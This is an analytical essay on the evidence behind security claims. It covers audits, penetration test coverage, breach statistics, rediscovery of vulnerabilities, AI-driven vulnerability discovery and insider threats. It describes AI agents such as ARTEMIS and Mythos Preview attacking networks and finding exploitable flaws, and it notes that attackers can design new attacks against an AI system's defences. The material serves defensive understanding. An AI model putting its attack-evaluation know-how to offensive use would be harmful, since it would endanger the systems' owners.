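The published figures do not show that departments overrated their defences before reviewers checked them. The National Audit Office does not set departments' own grades beside the reviewers' grades, so nobody can measure how far apart they were. The old self-assessments already gave poor results, and officials used them to estimate that only 25% of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. The reviews also gave poor results, but they showed in much more detail what was wrong and where.

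Even the reviewed results probably overstate how secure the government's systems are. Departments chose which systems to submit, and the scheme excluded "legacy" systems, old technology that is often easier to attack. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024 and rated 63 of them as likely to cause problems that would be serious. Nobody has a detailed assessment of how secure the legacy systems are.

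The Audit Office of New South Wales checked the accuracy of state agencies' self-assessments for its report *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy*. All nine agencies it examined had overstated how well they met at least one of 20 mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. Seven could not produce evidence for their ratings on the Essential Eight, basic protections recommended by Australia's national cyber security agency. According to FST Media, two agencies had reported having an approved cyber security plan when they did not have one.

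All nine agencies overstated their compliance with at least one requirement, but most of their individual ratings may well have been accurate. If every agency had a 10% chance of overstating each of 20 requirements, independently, auditors would find at least one overstatement at all nine about 31% of the time. With a 5% chance, they would do so only about 2% of the time, so overstatement was probably not rare. An agency with no evidence for a rating may also deserve it and merely keep poor records.

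The agencies also admitted that their defences were weak overall. In the vast majority of 103 self-assessments across the state government, agencies reported level zero or one, the two lowest levels on the Essential Eight, according to iTnews' *NSW govt warned its cyber resilience needs "urgent attention"*. In 70% of the self-assessments, they reported level zero for blocking unapproved programs. The auditors agreed that the state's defences were poor.

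This is the clearest case here of self-assessments matching inspections, and both found weak security. An agency gains little by understating its security, unless it wants a larger budget, so an admission of weakness is usually more credible than a claim of strength. Agencies can evidently describe their security roughly correctly while still exaggerating some details.

New South Wales did not follow the audit with regular checks. iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* quotes a senior official as telling the auditors that agencies comply more readily if "someone might be looking over their shoulder". The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) later reviewed the agencies' returns for 2024. By then 59% of agencies still had no independent assurance of their self-assessments, according to IDM's *NSW Government's Digital Defences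 Found Wanting*. Even so, 27 of 66 agencies disclosed a total of 152 serious risks, and they rated their own remedies for 28 of those risks as largely or totally ineffective.

### Honest error and misstatement for gain

The agencies in New South Wales had little money at stake in their answers. Companies that handle sensitive information for the Pentagon have a great deal at stake, because their contracts require them to implement a list of NIST security controls and report a score for how fully they have done so. A company starts from the maximum score of 110 and subtracts points for each missing control, with more for the important ones. The lowest possible score is −203.

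In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. The company had admitted to missing controls worth 6 points out of a possible 313, while the consultant found that it was missing controls worth 252. The company left the old score in the Pentagon's records until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It accepted responsibility for these facts in a March 2025 settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

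The original 104 could have been an honest mistake, though a very large one. The company also admitted that it had no consolidated written security plan for its systems from 2018 until the month it reported the score, so whoever worked out the figure may have had little to go on. But from July 2022 the company knew what the consultant had found, and it didn't correct the score it had given its customer for another eleven months. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a law firm's note, describes this as the first settlement of its kind based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outsider gave it a lower one.

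The case began when the company's head of security sued in January 2023, under a law that lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf. The complaint alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. MORSECORP's admissions do not cover what its executives knew in 2021, so that part remains an allegation. The head of security also had a financial interest, since the whistleblower's share of the settlement was $851,000. But by early 2023 the person responsible for the company's security plainly disagreed with the score on file, which shows that a company's official claim can be far more optimistic than the judgment of the people who guard its systems.

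The 246-point gap is a poor guide to how much the typical contractor inflates its score, because cases like this come to light when somebody inside the company complains and prosecutors think they can win. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts this settlement as the ninth over cyber security since the Justice Department started pursuing such cases in 2021, and the third about knowing failure to apply NIST controls. Auditors would have to rescore a random sample of contractors to learn how many inflate their scores and by how much.

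The score also measures compliance, which is only loosely related to resisting attack. A contractor that deserves its score of 104 could still have a flaw like that of the weapon that had its access rules in order but sent passwords unencrypted, and one with a score of −142 might go years without a theft.

Dishonesty is easier to tell from error if we know what the defenders knew, when they learned it, and whether they then corrected the claim. The weapons officials seem mostly to have believed what they said, although a programme manager has obvious reasons to want to believe it. The two Australian agencies that reported having plans that did not exist are harder to excuse, because whether a document exists is not a matter of judgment. But seven of the nine agencies had also left the standard wording of their formal declaration unchanged rather than describing their actual situation, which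 looks more like carelessness than deceit. An independent check can catch both lies and sincere errors, whereas fines can deter lies but will not correct a wrong number that someone sincerely believes.

### Why better defences can go with more breaches

Inspectors judge whether defences look sound, while a breach shows that they failed. But simply checking whether organisations that rate their security highly suffer fewer breaches can give the wrong answer. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows that simple statistics can make organisations appear more likely to be compromised if they spend more on security or install updates.

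One cause is that attackers choose their targets. Imagine that they often attack banks and seldom bother with florists, and that strong security halves the risk for both. Most banks have strong security and most florists do not:

| | Strong security | Weak security |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 banks | 160 of 800 breached (20%) | 80 of 200 breached (40%) |
| 1,000 florists | 4 of 200 breached (2%) | 32 of 800 breached (4%) |
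| All together | 164 of 1,000 breached (16.4%) | 112 of 1,000 breached (11.2%) |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that strong security makes breaches more likely.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, analysed more than 100,000 incidents and found that the financial sector faces more attacks than other sectors but suffers lower costs on average. They attribute the lower costs to the sector's proportionately greater investment in security. That is plausible, though finance also differs from other industries in many other ways.

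Another cause is reverse causation, in which a breach leads a company to improve its security. If intruders breach a company in March, it may well hire a security team in June. A survey in December will then record both a good security team and a recent breach. To avoid this, researchers have to measure security first and count breaches afterwards.

For *A New Approach to Quantifying*, Gandal, Riordan and Bublil assembled data on the vulnerabilities, precautions, attempted email attacks and breaches of just under 1,000 small and medium-sized British firms. They found meaningful correlations between breaches and the other three measures. But the data are a snapshot, so they cannot show whether a firm took precautions before or after a breach. Bublil works for Kovrr, which sells estimates of cyber risk and so benefits if such data prove useful.

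Differences in detection also distort the comparison, because companies can report only the breaches they notice, and companies with better defenses are often better at noticing them. If a careful company has a 10% chance of a breach each year and an 80% chance of noticing one, it has an 8% chance of reporting a breach. A careless company with a 20% chance of a breach and a 30% chance of noticing one has only a 6% chance of reporting a breach, so it looks safer even though it is twice as likely to suffer one.

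Woods and Böhme conclude that once researchers account for how much attackers threaten an organisation and how exposed it is, signs of good security do explain a substantial part of the variation in compromises. They explain more when a study uses several signs at once. That makes sense if security can't be observed directly and each sign is only a rough guide to it, just as five exams are a better guide to a student's mathematical ability than one. A customer should likewise learn more from several facts about a supplier, such as how quickly it installs updates and how many of its old servers can be reached from the internet, than from a single score.

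Those results concern the state of the defences, not what defenders believe about them, so they leave open whether a defender's confidence is also a useful sign. A direct test would be to ask several hundred security chiefs each January how likely their company is to be breached, and then count breaches without relying on the chiefs to notice them, for instance by looking for stolen data on sale. The test would also have to allow for how attractive each company is to attackers. Otherwise, security chiefs at banks might look overconfident only because banks are attacked more often, while those at companies that attackers ignore might look like good judges.

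### What a quiet year proves

Suppliers often point out that they have had no known breach. This is some evidence that nobody has broken in, but it is far from proof, because a supplier can fail to notice a breach. Suppose a customer thinks there was a 20% chance that somebody broke into a payroll company last year, and a 50% chance that the company would have noticed if so. Out of 100 such companies, intruders would break into 20, and 10 of those would notice. The other 10 would report no breach, as would the 80 that had no intruders. Of the 90 companies reporting no breach, 10 would therefore have had one, so the customer's estimate should fall from 20% to about 11%.

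If p is the initial estimate of the chance that a company has been breached, and d is the chance that it would notice and report a breach, then the chance of a breach when the company reports none is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). With p at 20%, the estimate falls to 2.4% if the company would notice and report nine breaches in ten, but only to 16.7% if it would notice and report one in five.

For a customer, d is usually lower than the company's own chance of detecting a breach, because some companies notice a breach and keep quiet. If the payroll company notices half of its breaches and tells its customers about half of those, d is 25% and silence leaves a risk of about 16%. This information is hard to get even within government. Some British departments have been reluctant to tell other parts of government about their incidents, according to the National Audit Office, and no public data show how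 many cyber attacks central government suffers. Of the figures that do exist, attacks reported to the NCSC fell slightly, from 2,005 to 1,957, in the year to August 2024, while breaches that central government reported to the data protection regulator rose from 65 to as many as 114 in the year to June.

Intruders can stay hidden for more than a year. GAO reports that attackers used a contractor's login to get into the networks of the US Office of Personnel Management, where they remained for at least 14 months. They stole the personnel files of 4.2 million employees and background information on 21 million people.

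All this concerns the past year, but a customer mostly cares about the next one. The earlier comparison of companies with annual breach risks of 5% and 30% assumed that someone would notice every breach, so a year with none noticed shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.4. If each company notices only half of its breaches, the chances of such a year are 97.5% and 85%, and the factor drops to about 1.15. To rule out an annual risk of 5% with the usual confidence, the customer would then need 119 years with no noticed breach instead of 59.

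The problem gets worse if the careless company is also worse at noticing intruders. The careful company described above has a 92% chance of a silent year, and the careless one has a 94% chance. A customer who knew nothing else about them should treat silence as very slight evidence that a company is the careless one.

A supplier's record of years without a known breach is more convincing if the supplier can show how well its staff detect intruders. It can measure this by hiring testers to break in unannounced and counting how often its staff catch them. If they catch nine out of ten, and real intruders are no stealthier than the testers, then detecting no breaches is fairly good evidence that none occurred. In some of the weapons tests that GAO reviewed, the staff did not catch any of the testers.

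## How much of a system a penetration test covers

A company that hires penetration testers can learn how often its staff notice an intruder, but most companies hire them to find the ways in before a criminal does. Readers of the testers' report have to judge how many ways in the testers missed. That number depends on the test's coverage, and people use "coverage" to mean at least four different things.

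In a test of the payroll company, coverage of code is the share of its software that the testers read or ran. Coverage of weaknesses is the share of its exploitable flaws that they could have found. Coverage of routes is the share of the ways into the company that they examined. Those routes include its website, its employees' inboxes, the firm that maintains its printers and the back door of the office. Coverage of methods is the share of attackers' techniques that they tried, such as guessing passwords or phoning the help desk and pretending to be a locked-out employee.

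Only code coverage is easy to measure, because it only requires counting lines. A company can also count how many of the known attack techniques in a catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK its testers tried, but no catalogue includes techniques that nobody has seen yet. Nobody has a complete list of a real system's weaknesses or of the routes into it, so the share of them that a test covered is unknown.

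Testers can cover all the code and still miss the weakness in it. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, took six known flaws in widely used software, all publicly linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. They gave three other AI models the file containing each flaw, without describing the flaw, and allowed each model three attempts at each file. The models found the right flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. One of the files, from the Linux kernel, had only 518 lines, yet all nine attempts at it failed. The harm from that flaw arises elsewhere in the kernel, so the file shows little sign of it. Typically, a model settled early on another plausible problem in the same file.

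The models had at most 15 minutes for each stage, and the one labelled Claude Opus 4.7 has the technical identifier of a model from May 2025, so the success rate probably understates what the best models of 2026 could do with more time.

### What the rules of a test leave out

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack the computer science networks of a large university, which had about 8,000 machines, and asked each for at least ten hours of work. The testers scanned the network automatically and then examined whatever looked promising. Ten hours spread evenly would have allowed four and a half seconds per machine. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, so these testers had less time than usual, and a shortage of time mainly reduces coverage of code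 and weaknesses.

The agreed scope limits the routes testers can take into a system. Here it consisted of 12 sections of the network and excluded the university's suppliers and cloud providers, although a real intruder might well start with one of those. Bans on certain techniques limit their methods, and in this test they could not trick staff with fake emails, lock users out of their accounts, overload services or destroy data. The access testers start with determines which parts of the system they can reach. Each tester had an account with a student's permissions, so the test covered what a student, or a thief with a student's password, could do, but not what a dishonest administrator could.

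These rules are sensible because aggressive scanning can disrupt a network's services and a test attack on a database can delete real records. But criminals do not have to follow the rules. The rules favoured the testers in one respect, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

What reviewers find also depends on their instructions. In *Less is More* (2022), researchers asked about 150 developers to review code that contained two vulnerabilities. Among those who received no instructions about security, 3% found one vulnerability and 21% found the other. Among those told to look for security problems, some of whom were also given a checklist, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second. A general code review that mentions no security flaws is therefore very weak evidence that the code has none.

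People tend to leave out these limits when they report a clean result. Suppose testers spend two weeks on the payroll company's customer website, find nothing serious, and state the scope on the second page of their report. The security chief tells the board that the testers found no serious vulnerabilities, and the sales department tells customers that independent experts have tested the company's security. Nobody has lied, but the customers now feel reassured about the salary database, which the testers never touched.

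Readers can easily mistake a penetration test for a check of the whole system, because testers write down what they found but rarely list every server, employee and supplier they left out. The company usually has a say in the scope, and its managers may prefer to exclude the old server that everyone worries about. The British government's GovAssure reviews, for example, excluded the government's oldest technology.

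### How much different testers find

To measure directly what share of a system's weaknesses testers find, researchers need a list of those weaknesses beforehand. In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, which fits other evidence that experience is a poor guide to security judgment. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a client who wants fewer missed flaws probably must accept more false alarms.

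No complete list of flaws exists for a live network, but comparing several testers gives some idea of what each one missed. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study found 49 distinct flaws between them, and individuals found from 3 to 13. The best tester found 27% of the known flaws and the average tester about 14%. As shares of all the flaws in the network, these percentages are too high unless the ten testers found them all.

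The ten testers probably did not find every flaw, because their findings overlapped so little. They made 69 valid findings in total. Eight testers found the same flaw in a tool for controlling Windows machines remotely, and six found the same flaw in a server's management page. That leaves 55 findings for the other 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws had only one finder. The university would have missed each of those 39 without the tester who found it, and they make up more than half of all the findings. A similar eleventh tester would probably have found several new flaws.

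Even so, all ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a machine or administrator privileges. Any one tester's findings could have refuted a claim that the network was secure, but no tester came close to listing everything that needed repair.

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same network. One version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and came second overall under a scoring system that rewarded difficulty and severity. It missed the Windows flaw that eight of the ten people had found, largely because it struggled with graphical screens. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the human testers could not, because the testers' browsers blocked its outdated encryption. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was noticing where to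 look. The underlying models date from 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026, so the kinds of flaws they miss have probably changed. A mixed team should still cover more than people or AI alone, as long as the two miss different flaws.

Techniques differ in their blind spots as well. In 2011 Austin and Williams compared four ways of finding flaws in two systems that store patients' records:

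- planned manual testing, in which a person works through written test cases
- exploratory manual testing, in which a person improvises
- automated attack tools
- static analysis, in which a program scans the source code without running it

Austin and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system and again found that the techniques turned up largely different flaws. Static analysis found the most coding errors, while planned manual testing found the most design flaws, such as not requiring a login where one is needed.

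Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code, about eight times as many as the largest earlier system. Every technique again found flaws that the others missed. Static analysis found the most flaws, but exploratory manual testing found more severe ones, so choosing a technique by its number of findings would have misled a company that cared mostly about serious flaws. All four systems hold medical records, and students did much of the testing on OpenMRS, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

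### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish there are, also works on software flaws if two teams test the same system separately. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, its 10 flaws are a third of 30, the estimated total. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. The teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 distinct flaws, so an estimated 12 remain undiscovered.

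The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would have been 40 flaws in total, with 21 unseen, if the teams had shared 3 flaws, and 24 in total, with 7 unseen, if they had shared 5.

The method also assumes that the flaws the first team found were no easier for the second team to find than the others. This is often false, because some flaws are easy to find and similar testers look in the same places. For example, a system might have 60 flaws, 10 easy to find and 50 hard. If each team has an 80% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 4% chance of finding any hard one, each will find 10 flaws on average, and they will share between 6 and 7, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 15. The teams will have found 13 or 14 flaws between them, so the company will think one or two remain, when the true number is about 46.

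Teams that use different techniques can cause the opposite error. If one team scans source code and the other improvises attacks, they may find few of the same flaws, which makes the estimated total far too high. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither team could have found, such as one in a server outside the scope. A large estimate of unseen flaws from two similar teams is therefore a serious warning, but a small estimate is weak evidence that few flaws remain.

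### Why the rule of three fails against an opponent

If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". It approximates the earlier calculation that 59 quiet years are needed to be 95% confident that the annual breach risk is below 5%. The rule works because, for small p, the chance of no failures is roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which drops to 5% when np is about 3.

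The rule works well for accidents. If 300 randomly chosen hard drives run for a year without failing, the buyer can expect fewer than 1% of similar drives to fail in a year. The same reasoning seems natural for 300 failed attacks.

Suppose the payroll company's website has 1,000 pages, and one of them has a flaw that exposes the salary database. Testers choose 300 pages at random and try to break each one. There is a 70% chance that the flawed page is not among the 300, in which case they find nothing. By the rule of three, they then conclude that fewer than 1% of the pages are vulnerable. They are right, since the true figure is 0.1%, but an attacker can write a program that tries all 1,000 pages, and he will get the database.

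A low rate of vulnerable pages does little to show that a system is secure when an attacker needs only one. The 3/n bound applies only to future attempts drawn from the same source as the trials, but an attacker can search for attempts that work. Developers who test an AI system's defences against a fixed list of attacks have the same problem, because an attacker can design a new attack for those defences.

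The rule does apply if each trial is a whole test by a separate team. If 30 independent teams had all failed to get in, a 31st team from the same market would probably have less than a 10% chance of succeeding. But hardly any company hires 30 teams, and the estimate would not necessarily apply to next year's criminals, who do not come from that market.

### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Fixing the flaws that testers find protects a company only against attackers who would have used those flaws. The protection therefore depends on how often independent searchers find the same flaws, which researchers call rediscovery.

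In 2017 two groups published very different estimates of how often separate people discover the same software flaw. RAND, a research institute, studied a private stockpile of "zero-days", flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that the flaws had an average life of 6.9 years.

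*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) summarises a study by Herr, Schneier and Morris of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. Between 15% and 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android vulnerabilities, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) puts earlier published estimates at 1% to 9%.

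Herr and Schneier explain that their question differed slightly from RAND's. RAND looked at how long an intelligence agency's collection of flaws would stay secret, whereas they looked at how often a second party finds the same flaw. A stockpile may also contain flaws that are unusually hard to find, because a flaw that others could soon discover is hardly worth keeping.

Suppose the payroll company's testers find ten flaws in its software and it fixes them all. At these rates, outsiders would have found at most two of the ten in the coming year. The repairs are still worth making, but most of the flaws attackers find next year may be ones the testers missed. These rates come from widely used software. Overlap is probably much higher for obvious mistakes on a company's own network, such as the Windows flaw that eight of ten testers found.

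AI seems to have made it more common for different people to find the same bug. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), wrote that the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day. He said that most were correct, and that every day different people now reported the same bug, which had never happened before. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. These are maintainers' impressions, and more reports would produce more duplicates even if everyone searched differently. But people who search with the same few models may well find the same flaws.

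Two teams that use the same model will share many findings, so capture–recapture will underestimate how many flaws remain. Fixing the flaws they find is also more valuable than it was in 2017, because an attacker with that model would presumably have found many of the same ones.

### What AI searches found in heavily tested software

People and machines have tested browsers, operating systems and popular open-source programs for years. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. It said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which suggests that earlier tests had missed many weaknesses.

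Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in an update in May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing a newer Anthropic model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier one. If nearly all of the 271 were already present in Firefox 148, the earlier search had found less than a tenth of the flaws that the two searches found together.

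Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be high or critical, but this assumes that the unexamined findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the examined ones.

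Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that almost none of these flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. By the update, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says that developers were still early in the usual 90-day repair period, that its count probably missed some patches, and that volunteers could not keep up. That is plausible, and the outside firms' checks are better evidence than the company's word alone. Still, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings had led to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so outsiders could inspect very few of them.

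People also disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a much less clear gain in discovering them. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

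The earlier tests missed the flaws, whether a better model or a bigger budget later uncovered them. The dispute over which one did so therefore makes little difference to coverage, though it matters a great deal to anyone choosing a model.

The main counterexample is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars, televisions and almost every other device with an internet connection. *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) includes the result of the first Mythos scan, which curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, published in May. The model examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false alarms about documented behaviour. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to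 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone.

Stenberg correctly warned at the time against concluding that curl had almost no flaws left. Within weeks, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, already a record. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the release fixed 18, one of which had been in the code for 25 years. By November, daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg had expected it to publish roughly 30 by the middle of the year. New code may have introduced some of the later ones, but a single scan by a very capable model had evidently missed dozens of flaws.

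The count also depends on what people agree to call a vulnerability. In November another Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers accepted 5, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that 3 were not bugs. The last report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had recently raised its standards because many AI reports describe combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

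Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws people find. Infosecurity Magazine cites research by the security company VulnCheck showing that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. The true rate may be higher because some attacks go unnoticed. Still, a system with a hundred unknown flaws is not necessarily a hundred times more likely to suffer a breach than a system with one.

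### What a good test establishes

A successful break-in is the most definite result a penetration test can produce. It disproves the claim that the system is secure and shows the defenders what to fix. Testers can also answer some narrow questions completely. They cannot try every attack on 8,000 machines, but they can try the factory password on every one and find out whether any accepts it. The result covers only the machines on their list, and forgotten servers are the most likely both to be missing from that list and to still have their factory passwords.

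If the testers fail to break in, their report gives the customer a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take. For example, they might state in their report that four people with a junior employee's account did not reach the salary database in two weeks. The customer can compare that team with the attackers she fears, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that similar teams would also fail. At 95% confidence, one failed attempt rules out only a success rate above 95% for such teams, and three rule out only a rate above 63%.

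A company can learn more from a penetration test that fails to break in if it knows how good its testers are. It can, for example, plant ten flaws in a copy of the system beforehand and count how many the testers find. If they find eight, they probably find most flaws of that difficulty. They are likely to find a smaller share of real flaws, because the company can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of.

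Repeated searches by many different people provide the best evidence. When Stenberg wrote in May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, yet its last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. Its maintainers have good evidence that serious flaws are rare enough to have escaped a very large number of people looking for them, though they cannot say that curl has few flaws overall.

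## What inside knowledge adds to an attack

The professionals who attacked the university's network had a student's login and a few hours each. Most employees start much closer to what a thief wants. An insider is someone with legitimate access to a system, authority over it or non-public knowledge of it. Different people often hold these advantages.

At the payroll company, a database administrator has access because the system lets her read the salary records. A night cleaner has physical access because his key opens the server room. The finance director may have no database login, but she has authority, so a clerk will probably send her a file if she asks. An engineer who left last year has neither access nor authority, but he remembers which old server nobody updates, and he can tell anyone.

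Knowledge is the hardest of these to take back, because the company cannot make the engineer forget the server. It can cancel his account on the day he leaves, and it can limit the finance director's authority by requiring a second signature.

### Which defences depend on ignorance

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design, so that an army loses nothing if the enemy captures a description of it. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to whole systems, which should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about them except the key. The key is a secret, such as a password, that the owner can choose at random and replace.

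Dozens of people have to know a system's design to build and repair it, and any of them can leak the design, but very few need the key. A company can also replace a leaked key in minutes, while a new design may take years.

The payroll company can apply the principle by imagining that it has published everything except its keys. A good password would still work. A copy of the database on an unlisted web page with no password would be open to everyone. An alarm that sounds when somebody copies more than 1,000 records in a day would still catch a careless thief, but not one who knew the limit and copied 900.

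A secret address can work like a key if it is hard enough to guess. Suppose the company builds its addresses from a product name and a year. An outsider who can think of 50 products and 10 years has 500 addresses to try, and a program can try them all in seconds. If each address ended in 20 random letters, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a program making a million guesses a second would need about 630 trillion years to try them all. The address would still be a poor key, because browsers and servers record the addresses people visit.

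A company can still keep its designs secret. Secrecy slows outsiders down, and the longer they spend searching, the more chances staff have to notice them. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who already knows the design, so a defender shouldn't rely on it when claiming that a system resists insiders. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the attacker knows the kernel's code and configuration.

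Kerckhoffs's principle also applies to the Pentagon officials who dismissed bad test results because the testers knew too much. The testers had classified specifications of their targets, according to Lawfare's *Summary* of the audit. An official who says that an enemy without those specifications would have failed concedes that the weapon's security depends partly on keeping them secret. He may be right about today's enemy, but his claim would no longer hold if an engineer leaked them. GAO also found that several test teams got past the defences with free, publicly available information or software, so some of the weapons lacked even the protection of secrecy.

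### Attacks with and without the source code

The cleanest way to measure what inside knowledge adds is to have the same attacker try the same system with and without it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) did this with AI agents and business-logic vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in the rules a program follows rather than in its low-level code. For example, a payroll website might let any employee approve his own pay rise. The agents attacked each program from outside, and again with access to its source code.

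Together, the agents found 41 of the vulnerabilities without the source code and 58 with it, an increase of 41%. They found 36 both ways, 22 only with the code and 5 only without it. Having the code should rarely make a flaw harder to find, so those 5 are probably mostly due to luck, as are presumably a few of the 22. Even with the code, the agents missed most of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark.

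Every AI system did better with the code, but the largest improvement was six times the smallest. A system's success without the code poorly predicted how much it gained. MiniMax M2.5 came last overall, but with the code it found 7.6% of the vulnerabilities, while Kimi K2.6 found 6.8%. A company that has seen an attacker fail from outside therefore cannot easily predict how the same attacker would do with a leaked copy of its software.

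Aikido, which sells automated penetration tests, reports a much larger effect. Its *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* covers more than 1,000 tests. Those with access to source code found seven times as many high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities and needed 15 agent launches per finding instead of 31. But the company wants customers to share their code, and those who do may have systems of a different size or buy different tests from those who don't. The sevenfold figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of what knowledge alone adds.

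Both comparisons also leave out much of what an insider knows. An attacker cannot learn from source code which manager approves requests without reading them, or that operators ignore an alarm because it is always red. Sometimes a hint is enough. Lin and colleagues' agent, for example, found flaws it had missed once it was given hints.

Access seems to have mattered more than knowledge for the weapon that kept out remote users but not insiders or "near-siders". According to GAO, the Pentagon defines insiders as people who are authorised to use a system and can physically reach at least part of it. Near-siders have physical access but no authorisation, and remote users have neither. Since near-siders also got in, physical access was apparently enough without a login.

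### What figures on insider breaches count

People inside the affected organisation played a part in 12% of 22,345 breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches. The figure includes honest mistakes, such as an employee leaving a database open to the internet. Where the insider's role was known, 75% were ordinary users and 19% were system administrators.

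A closer measure of deliberate abuse is "privilege misuse", in which people misuse access they legitimately hold. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 3% of breaches to it in 2026, down from 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. The share may have fallen because other kinds of breach increased, rather than because staff became more honest. The largest category, intrusions that take several steps, rose from 53% to 61% in 2026.

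These figures are a poor measure of how often inside access or knowledge helps an attacker, because Verizon sorts breaches by who carried them out. Contractors count as internal, former employees count as external even if they still know the systems well, and suppliers have a separate category. A foreign spy who logs in with a stolen staff password is an external attacker, so the Office of Personnel Management theft, which began with a contractor's login, would count as external.

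Third parties such as suppliers were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30%. That figure is too broad to show how often insiders helped attackers, because it includes attacks through flaws in a supplier's software, which didn't require an insider's help.

All of these are breaches that somebody noticed. An employee who copies files she is allowed to read may leave nothing suspicious in the logs, so deliberate insider theft is probably among the most undercounted kinds of breach.

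### The thief who oversaw the leak inquiry

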